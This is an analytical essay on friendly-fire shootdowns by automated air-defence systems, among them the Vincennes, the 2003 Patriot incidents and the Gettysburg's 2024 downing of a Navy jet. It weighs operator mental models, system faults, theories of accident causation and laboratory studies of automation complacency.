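The airliner was well inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre. But the large screen showed the airway as a single line, which made the aircraft look off course. Rogers had also seen that airliners usually kept very close to the centre, so he treated this aircraft's distance from the line as a sign of danger.

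The weapons consoles caused a different problem. At about 20 miles, the missile system supervisor began pressing the button to request a guidance radar, and he pressed it more than 20 times in under two minutes. The system rejected the requests because the air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator was pressing "assign" and "engage", and the console repeatedly responded with "select weapon". He needed to press "Standard missile", which he did three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

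This is the clearest case on the ship of an operator misunderstanding how the equipment worked. The mistake did not cause the attack and, if anything, delayed the launch, but it occupied the officer who would normally have checked the air picture. Crist thought that putting an inexperienced person in this post had deprived Rogers of a second check on the reports. Fogarty found that Rogers's reorganisation had left the coordinator working largely as a console operator.

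### Why the airliner did not answer

The airliner's failure to answer warnings strongly influenced Rogers. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox gives seven and three. The task force told arriving ships in a briefing that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft." If neither a fighter nor an airliner was expected to answer, silence could not help distinguish them.

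Silence on the civilian distress frequency should have been more informative, because an American notice from 1987 had asked pilots in the Gulf to monitor it. Crowe called the airliner's crew negligent for not doing so. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Fogarty also found that a pilot could not tell from the warnings which aircraft the ship was calling. The ship's only suitable radio was tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels to reach air traffic control could take an hour.

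The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, held its own inquiry and found that the airliner had no equipment to receive the military frequency, and that its crew either were not monitoring the civilian one or did not recognise that the calls were meant for them. Rogers's mistake here concerned civilian pilots, not Aegis.

### Whether the errors changed the outcome

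Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently. He wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied solely on the system's data. Fogarty still considered the decision to fire prudent, given what the crew had told Rogers and how little time he had. Rogers made that decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the threat.

Crowe agreed that the crew had made mistakes but did not think they were critical. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could send a civilian code and fly along an airway. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and even an aircraft at 13,000 feet was low enough to attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense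 Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of a "sense of inexorability" about the shootdown at the press briefing where he and Crowe released the findings.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait for better evidence, so he had not made up his mind. The rules of engagement required him to identify an aircraft positively before attacking it, unless it showed hostile intent. The reported dive at increasing speed was strong evidence of such intent. Accurate data would have shown a steady climb and a civilian code. Crowe is right that this would not have proved the aircraft harmless, but it would have been evidence against hostile intent. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators for establishing that an aircraft was not hostile. Crist, who also thought Rogers had acted correctly, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

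David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, heard the same F-14 report and followed the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. He decided it was no threat because it was at 11,000 feet, was not emitting a fighter's radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner. Carlson had an easier decision because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards him. Still, the information was good enough for him to reject the F-14 label.

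Carlson did not pass his assessment to the Vincennes because, Cox writes, he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture than he had. The radar did provide a better picture, but Carlson could not have known that the people reading it were telling Rogers something different from what it showed.

Fogarty's reading is therefore more convincing, though the evidence supports nothing stronger than his "might". Inquiries can rarely establish what a commander would have done with better information.

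Later critics objected less to Rogers's final decision than to how he came to face it. Cox writes that Rogers had lobbied for a more active role and that his ship had entered Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the gunboats. The first public version of Fogarty's report omitted this, and Crowe later admitted that he had been wrong to say the ship was in international waters. Other American commanders in the area thought that Rogers's aggressiveness had got him into trouble. If they were right, some of the time pressure that both admirals cited in his defence was avoidable.

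### Which beliefs were wrong

The crew's errors had different sources, and some had more than one.

| Error | Main source | What would probably have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching the military IFF code to the airliner | Mistaken model of Aegis, or a lapse under pressure | Training on the gate, or a gate that follows the selected track |
| Pressing "engage" instead of choosing a weapon | Mistaken model of Aegis | More practice at the console |
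| Looking up 4474 after the number had changed, if this misled anyone | Display, which hid the change | An alert when the computer renumbers a track |
| Treating the airliner as off course | Display, and a belief about how airliners fly | Showing the airway's full width |
| Reporting a climb as a descent | Belief that an attack was under way, probably with a misread number | An altitude trend on the large screens |
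| Treating radio silence as a sign of hostility | Belief about civilian pilots | Clearer warnings and a radio link to air traffic control |

Only the first two errors clearly concern how Aegis worked, and of those two, only the first made the airliner seem more dangerous. That error was probably the most harmful of the six, because it gave the crew a specific enemy to expect. Their belief that the aircraft was an F-14 then affected how they understood its altitude, course and silence. Training on the IFF equipment might have prevented that belief.

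A better understanding of the system would not have removed the crew's other reasons for alarm. They were expecting an attack that weekend, and their instructions already required them to assume the aircraft was an enemy. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. An operator who understood the system perfectly would have known that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, climbing, and transmitting a civilian code, but would still have had to judge what it was.

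## Navy practice after Vincennes and the shootdowns since 2024

The crew of the Vincennes had to identify an aircraft in under four minutes, during a gunfight. Aegis also allows a crew to make some of these judgements in advance, by writing rules for the computer to apply.

### How Aegis crews fix decisions in advance

The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia for the book *Army of None* (2018), describes the automation as carrying out decisions people have already made. He writes that crews draft the statements before a deployment to suit the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. At sea, the crew switches them on and off, singly or in groups, as the danger changes.

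Auto-Special is the statement that fires weapons. Some others only help identify tracks or clear the display, and a crew can use these while doing the rest by hand.

Scharre also describes the fire inhibit switch, a key that physically blocks launches until someone turns it. A ship can therefore have Auto-Special active but be unable to fire. Patriot batteries were in a similar state in April 2003, when they kept their launchers on standby in automatic mode, and the ship's setup carries the same risk. If a track already met the conditions for firing, an officer who turned the key only to be ready would in principle start the engagement.

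Suppose a statement sets the computer to fire at any track that is low, fast, heading for the ship and not answering the ship's IFF query. An anti-ship missile meets all four conditions. A Navy jet returning to its carrier may well meet the first three, so only its IFF reply protects it. If the ship's own IFF equipment fails, the computer gets no reply and treats the jet as meeting the fourth condition too. A sailor who knew the statement by heart could still be astonished when the ship fired, because predicting that also requires knowing that the IFF equipment has failed.

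The 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote calls training "a never-ending process" that should continue until actions become "almost second nature." Fast, practised reactions are useful against a missile but less useful when a radar contact has been mislabelled, and the Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns criticised "rote drills" for this reason.

Fleet commanders must also certify a ship before it deploys. A senior Navy official, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), said they certify a ship only if it is "manned, trained and equipped" for its mission. The official also said the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea. Certification cannot detect problems that arise after departure, such as broken equipment or a crew out of practice at working with other ships.

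### Whether the Army trusts machines and the Navy trusts people

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can create or reduce automation bias through its rules. The two systems can do nearly the same things, but Kahn and colleagues think the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy manuals warn them that equipment fails and make them responsible for the result.

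The contrast is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so its warnings may be a response to it. The manual also instructs crews to treat a silent contact as an enemy when time is short, which makes them rely on their IFF equipment when they have the least opportunity to check it.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the Vincennes fits poorly with the idea that trusting people is safer than trusting automation. Their description of it as a case of bias against automation overstates how much the crew doubted Aegis. The air defence officer relied on his colleagues, but he did not think his read-out was wrong. The captain of the frigate Sides, by contrast, kept quiet that morning because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis.

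The Army's record is just as mixed, since one Patriot crew in 2003 held its fire because it no longer trusted the system. The Army and Navy also differ in crew size and mission, and there have been too few accidents to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of attitudes to automation.

### The Gettysburg shoots down a Navy jet

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg made nearly the opposite mistake when it shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. A year after the shootdown, the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many of its conclusions removed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting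 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length.

The Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen on 21 December. About an hour later Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, failed for roughly three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. His ship had taken no part in planning the strikes.

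Late that night the jets began to return. The Gettysburg was landing a helicopter, which forced it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets still in the air were labeled "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

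At 11:25 p.m. GMT the Gettysburg fired at the first jet. The jet's two-man crew saw the launch and assumed that the target was a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second jet, which had recently refuelled from the first, was approaching the carrier when its crew saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot turned on the afterburners and delayed ejecting: "Give it one more second." The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, shaking the jet, and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

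The investigation treats the shots as the captain's decision, not the computer's. It found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense, it also criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

### What the crew believed about its equipment

Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks, and the IFF system had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted military exchange that succeeded Mode 4), or failed to match replies to tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

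Many sailors told investigators that IFF often failed. Yet TWZ reports that those on watch during the shootdown did not know it was failing then, because the faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command. The investigation refers to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a belief changes what silence implies about a contact. Suppose a working IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and from no missiles, while a broken one gets no replies. The table gives the chance that a silent contact is a friendly jet.

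| The crew's view of its IFF | If it expects 9 in 10 such contacts to be friendly jets | If it expects 1 in 10 to be |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly working | 15% | 0.2% |
| 30% likely to have failed | 74% | 3% |
| Certainly failed | 90% | 10% |

A crew that expected jets to be coming home would hold fire if it had even moderate doubt about its IFF. The Gettysburg's crew thought the jets had landed, which puts it nearer the right-hand column, where even a crew that knew its IFF was dead would conclude that the contact was probably a missile. Correcting the crew's belief about IFF might therefore not have been enough. The crew also needed to know that friendly aircraft were still in the air, which it could have learned from a working Link 16, because aircraft use it to broadcast their own position and identity.

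Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, puts more of the blame on the software. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out and based on unnamed sources, Eyer says the Navy delivered the ship's command software with faults it had not disclosed to the crew. Three kinds of message tended to get stuck in it: IFF replies, the position reports sent over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. One such operator had correctly identified the jet and reported it by pressing a button, but the report never got through. Aegis also sends an IFF query before every shot and will not fire at a contact that gives a valid Mode 5 reply, but this safeguard fails if the reply gets stuck.

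Navy officials later confirmed part of this, telling reporters that several faults in the Aegis software had put crews at risk and that the IFF problem affected many ships besides the Gettysburg. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on corrections. Eyer's claim that the Navy knew about the faults and hid them from the crew rests only on Eyer's sources.

Eyer goes too far in calling the shootdown inevitable, but he also writes that the crew might have averted it by following its own procedures. Another operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar coverage. The investigation likewise concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information" available to the captain, and said that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

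By the counterfactual test, the unreliability of IFF and Link 16 that night was fairly clearly a hidden state for the people on watch, created by a system fault. An operator who knew of it would have had reason to radio the carrier, which was bringing its jets in to land, and ask whether any were still out. How much time the crew had for such a call is uncertain, but the equipment problems existed beforehand and a short message could have reported them. Those who knew that IFF kept failing and still took a missing reply at face value are better described as having a mistaken model.

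### Why nobody stopped the firing

The Navy runs a strike group's defence under a system it calls command by negation. The cruiser's captain acts, and the admiral or a battle watch captain on the admiral's staff follows events and can overrule any action. This is supervisory control with a ship's crew in place of the machine, and it failed in a familiar way, with the supervisor slow to intervene. The admiral's staff had its first sign of trouble when its legal officer noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

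A prompt ceasefire order might not have prevented the attack on the second jet, since the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, but it would have protected any others still in the air. TWZ reports that people called for a ceasefire, but that the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them. According to Eyer, someone on the carrier also announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to notice.

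U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, weak cohesion in the strike group and too little training together. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before. One official told investigators that the ships' joint exercise should have lasted more than two days, because participants had hurried through a list of tasks without time to find out what did not work and try something else.

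Eyer adds that the Navy certified the Gettysburg despite a performance that would have failed in the 2000s, because it has too few cruisers to hold one back. This is one retired officer's report of what others said. Still, the admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa accepted a similar criticism when he signed the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that a proper assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude."

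### Which of the old causes returned

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Fighter, from the crew | Missile, from the computer | Missile, from a crew with faulty equipment |
| IFF | A sailor attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner | The Tornado's transponder failed without warning | The ship's equipment failed without the watch knowing |
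| Who had better information | The frigate Sides | Possibly other units, which the Tornado's battery could not easily contact | People on the carrier |
| Known faults that did not reach the operators | Not a major factor | Classification errors found in tests | IFF and Link 16 failures |
| Mode confusion | Did not cause the attack | Probable in the loss of the F/A-18 | None reported |

The Gettysburg case most resembles the loss of the Tornado. Both crews expected missiles and had poor links to people who might have corrected them. Both also received no IFF reply because equipment had failed, and an enemy would have given no reply either. The faults on the Gettysburg went unreported, much as the Army had failed to pass on what it knew about Patriot's errors.

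The Gettysburg and Vincennes crews were alike mostly in how their people behaved. Both crews were expecting an attack, and each had someone who raised the right possibility too quietly. They used the machine differently, as the Vincennes's officers did not look at the good data they had, while officers on the Gettysburg accepted bad data without question. Both ships belonged to a service that supposedly prefers human judgement, so that preference is a poor guide to which mistake a crew will make.

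### Shootdowns in the 2026 war with Iran

Two more friendly-fire incidents have occurred since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 1 March, US time, and that all six crew members survived. It was first rumoured that a ground system such as Patriot was responsible, but Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, points to video of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 attacking at close range, probably with heat-seeking missiles. A pilot fires these missiles by pressing a trigger, and a former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not.

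On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft was responsible. Two days after the crash, the Pentagon announced that it would use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

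Neither incident is yet evidence for or against any explanation of the older shootdowns. Both appear to involve one aircraft firing at another rather than a crew supervising an automatic air defence system. The military has also not published what the pilots saw or what they believed about their targets.

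## What accident investigations can show about cause

Four of the shootdowns have enough published evidence to compare their causes. The last column shows the result of the counterfactual test, assuming the same equipment and time.

| Incident | System error | Hidden state | Mistaken model | Time pressure | Could a better-informed operator have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No: Aegis recorded the airliner correctly, though its displays were hard to use | Possibly: the computer changed the airliner's track number without an alert | Probably: a supervisor seems to have thought that the IFF gate followed the selected track | Severe: under four minutes, during a gunfight | Possibly: without the F-14 report, the captain might have waited longer |
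| Tornado, 2003 | Yes: the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Yes: neither crew knew that the transponder had failed | Probably: the Patriot crew had learned to trust the system's labels | Severe: about one minute | Possibly: the computer might have relabelled the jet if the crew had waited, but waiting was dangerous if the missile was real |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes: Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist | Possibly: the tactical director may have had no view of the batteries' mode | Probably: the director did not expect "ready" to cause a launch | Severe: a missile seemed about to hit the battery | Probably, if the director meant only to prepare: the launchers could have stayed on standby during a check |
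| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes: the ship's IFF failed intermittently | Yes: the watch did not know that it was failing | Probably, for some: sailors knew that IFF often failed but accepted a missing reply | Severe at the end, but the faults were weeks old | Probably: knowing about the faults was a reason to radio the carrier |

This section excludes the 2003 incident in which an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, because the pilot was not supervising an automated weapon.

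It is at least probable that operators had a mistaken model of their system in all four cases, and the system made a serious error in three. The two explanations can be separated only in the Vincennes case, because Aegis had the right data. No case clearly shows a crew that understood its system well but faced behavior nobody could have foreseen. The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 comes closest, since neither the Army nor Raytheon could explain it at the time, but the director probably also misunderstood the effect of the order.

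Four investigated accidents cannot show that mistaken beliefs are the main cause of such accidents, partly because of how these four came to be investigated.

### The crews that held their fire

Military boards investigate attacks that went wrong. They rarely investigate when a crew notices a false label and holds its fire, so that crew's beliefs usually go unrecorded. This matters because a belief helps to explain accidents only if it is more common among crews that had accidents than among crews that faced the same problem and avoided one.

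Suppose investigators find the same mistaken belief in four crews that shot down friendly aircraft. If 95% of all crews hold that belief, there is an 81% chance of finding it in all four even if it has no effect on whether a crew fires. If only 20% hold it, the chance is 0.16%, so the finding would be strong evidence that the belief affects whether a crew fires. Patriot crews in 2003 were probably closer to the first case, because the Army had trained them all to trust the software.

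The few known interventions mostly came to light because something else went wrong nearby. People learned of the captain of the Sides, who correctly dismissed the F-14 report, because the Vincennes fired. Scharre describes a more famous example from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and suspected an error in the new computer system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

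Petrov's doubts about the computer helped him, and so did his knowledge of what a real attack ought to look like. Such knowledge helps a Patriot crew less, because a single ballistic missile is a plausible attack.

### Investigators with an interest in the answer

The public sees only part of what investigators find. The Pentagon classified the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot, and the Navy removed many conclusions from its Gettysburg report. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser's captain left after a standard two-year tour, and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause.

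The service that owns a weapon usually also investigates its failures. When Fogarty's findings about the Vincennes leaked in 1988, Time magazine reported suspicions in Washington that officials were stressing human error to shield Aegis from criticism. "The Navy has to protect the Aegis," a congressional aide said. The ship's tapes support Fogarty's judgement that Aegis had recorded the airliner correctly, so the suspicion does not undermine that finding, though it does give reason to ask what he left out.

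Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in Fogarty's 153-page report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Ding writes, based on an interview with someone who wrote a handbook on military accidents, that investigation boards are usually staffed by military operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so the boards tend not to investigate how a system was designed. In its short public summary of the Gettysburg case, the Navy's U.S. Fleet Forces Command also leaves out equipment problems, blaming training and teamwork without mentioning the failing IFF and Link 16.

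Findings deserve more weight when they embarrass the organisation that made them. Army psychologists traced the Patriot shootdowns to years of Army decisions, and the admiral who signed the Gettysburg investigation criticised his own assessment of the risk. The Tornado inquiry was unusual because the British investigated an attack by another country's weapon. Their account is easier to trust because they listed the faulty British transponder as a cause, along with the American computer's criteria.

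### The proposed reprimand of the tactical director

After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the battalion's tactical director for not stopping the engagement. According to Hawley, the board decided that there had been enough evidence to stop it after the missiles were launched. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning what happened.

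People who know the target was a Navy jet can easily pick out the clues that pointed to one. The director had to find those clues among everything else on the display, without knowing they mattered. In the few seconds before the missiles hit, the director would have had to notice the mistake, reject a track that several batteries had reported, and get an order to the crew controlling the missiles.

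Hawley also argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. This is a good reason not to punish the director, but it does not show that the board was wrong about the evidence. Minutes later, the officers of another battery examined a similar false track and held their fire, though they had more time and had not yet launched. The board may have been right that someone could have stopped the attack, even if it was wrong to blame the director.

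The counterfactual test is open to the same bias, since whoever applies it already knows which fact would have helped. The Navy's verdict on the Gettysburg's captain is open to it too. Breaking Defense reports that investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. But that information was spread among several people during the attack, and the investigators had time to put it together afterwards.

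Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by replaying the recorded data to trained crews who do not know the outcome, mixing in data from some real attacks, and counting how many crews fire. The tapes from the Vincennes would allow much of this test. Investigators could not do it properly for the F/A-18 shootdown because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

### Why blame settles on the nearest person

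Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish thinks operators similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447, one of Elish's examples, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Some mentioned only much later in the story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot had handed over control as designed, so under the certification rules it had not malfunctioned.

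Operators are more likely to be blamed for an accident when it becomes famous immediately, the machine has technically worked, and they appear to have had a chance to intervene. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry, that the machine had not performed as designed, and that its operators could not see that anything was wrong.

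The Vincennes fits this description well, but the Tornado fits less well because US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. Early rumours did blame the dead airmen, however, and both explanations drew attention away from Patriot.

Elish writes about how people assign responsibility for an accident, which is a separate question from what caused it. An operator's mistaken belief can contribute to an accident even when the operator receives far too much of the blame.

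### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

Some researchers reject the choice between a faulty system and a mistaken operator. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents can result from small failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw. He called these "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex here means that nobody can map all the ways the parts affect one another, and tightly coupled means that one failure leads to the next before people can respond.

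The classic case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's summary, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a pressure-release valve then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

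Even this much-studied accident is hard to classify because accounts of it differ. Scharre, following Perrow, writes that a repair tag covered the closed valve's indicator light. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room was linked to the valve's position, which would make the accident a clearer case of hidden state.

Hawley and Scharre both describe the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. The term fits the loss of the F/A-18, where radar interference, automatic mode and the new standby rule combined while a friendly jet was nearby. It fits the loss of the Tornado less well, because tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

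Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some institutions run complex, dangerous technology with very few accidents. These institutions learn from small failures and defer to experienced operators. They also centralise authority at some times and delegate it at others. This answers Perrow, who thought that tight coupling required central control, that complexity required local decisions, and that no organisation could fully provide both.

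Most of the evidence for high reliability comes from work such as peacetime flying, where Ding points out that safety does not have to compete with fighting an enemy. Aircraft carrier decks are a standard example of high reliability, but in spring 2025 the Truman, the carrier the Gettysburg had been protecting, lost one jet overboard during an evasive turn and another when an arresting wire failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the wire failure partly to inadequate maintenance, low staffing and insufficient training, and said combat had added to the strain. Nobody died, but the losses suggest that even highly reliable organisations become less reliable under pressure.

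### Ding's argument about software development

Ding objects that both schools start too late, when a weapon is already in service. The US military has typically bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements first and contractors design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators have little say until the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that, as a result, displays are confusing, developers miss some of the ways people will use a system, and known faults go uncorrected.

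In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. The developers knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they wrongly assumed that operators would not run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

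Ding's evidence on Aegis includes an interview with Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the 1970s Jaffe urged the company to display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, which would have contradicted the reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending. The managers who rejected the idea had some reasonable objections, including lack of space on the display and the radar's limited vertical precision. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

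Jaffe gave this account in 2023, long after the shootdown had made the missing display look important. Evidence from government auditors is less exposed to hindsight because they conducted their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown. They found that crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when an attack would come, from which direction, and what type it would be.

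Ding also examines the destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its crew became confused by touch-screen steering controls. Ding contrasts these accidents with Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that developed its programs with constant feedback from users. When its flight-planning tool began to fail during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team repaired it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was only one mission, and planning flights is very different from identifying missiles. Three accidents and one success also do not solve the selection problem, because they do not show how many systems developed by the waterfall process never had such an accident.

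### What evidence would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, because Ding accepts that poor development can create the complex, tightly coupled systems that worried Perrow and can prevent an organisation from becoming highly reliable. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what would reduce accidents.

| Explanation | What should reduce accidents | What would count against it |
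|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable system | More accurate labels, with the same crews | Crews make as many wrongful attacks with the better labels |
| Mistaken operators | Teaching crews how the system fails, with the same equipment | Well-informed crews fire wrongly as often as others |
| Normal accidents | Simpler systems, or more time between steps | Most accidents repeat faults that someone had already reported |
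| Lack of high reliability | Experienced crews in units that learn from small errors | Such units do no better with the same weapon |
| Poor software development | Feedback from operators early in the design | Systems designed with early feedback cause as many accidents |

Under Ding's strict test, strong evidence for the last explanation would be an accident that resulted from a known fault in development, if the fault had not made the system more complex and better training could not have dealt with it. The Tornado case does not quite meet this test because the Army, which knew about the classification error, could have warned its crews.

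Comparing armed forces that use the same weapon would help separate the effects of equipment and organisation, but accidents are too rare for this to work well. For example, both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 involved American batteries, but most of the Patriot batteries in the war were American, so two cases cannot show that allied crews were safer.

Exercises offer many more cases than accidents do. Scharre notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, where nobody is hurt. Because the organisers know what every aircraft is, they can count the crews that correctly held their fire as well as those that did not, and can ask both groups what they believed about the system.

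## Experiments on automation reliability and operators' mental models

In a laboratory, researchers can change either the machine or what people know about it, keep everything else the same, and count how often people step in. An investigator cannot rerun a shootdown this way. Few of these experiments have used weapon crews. Most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers, and some from pilots, plant operators and military cadets.

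### Why people supervise steady automation badly

The best-known experiments of this kind are reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others.

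*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992) describes the method for a group of 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which a gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position. If the routine detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it did not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. In the constant condition, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the participants and nine (56%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between those two levels.

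The two groups started out roughly equal. From the second block onwards, the group working with variable reliability did significantly better, and after the fourth it was catching more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up.

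Average reliability was about 72% in both conditions, so the difference came from the pattern of reliability. To the researchers' surprise, the level of reliability made no significant difference, and people whose routine missed seven malfunctions per block supervised it no better than people whose routine missed two.

To explain this, Parasuraman and colleagues borrow the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people often form a fixed view of a thing when they first meet it, and that repetition hardens the view. On this account, people whose automation always performs the same way decide early how much monitoring it needs, while those whose automation keeps changing never form a settled view. Competition for attention also matters. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whatever the pattern of reliability,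 so they could recognise a failure when they were looking at the gauges.

All 24 participants in the 1992 report also knew that failures would happen, because the researchers had told them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. This general knowledge did not keep their attention on the gauges. People supervised the variable routine better, even though it was the less predictable of the two from minute to minute. The experiment is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that failures of supervision come mainly from unpredictable machines.

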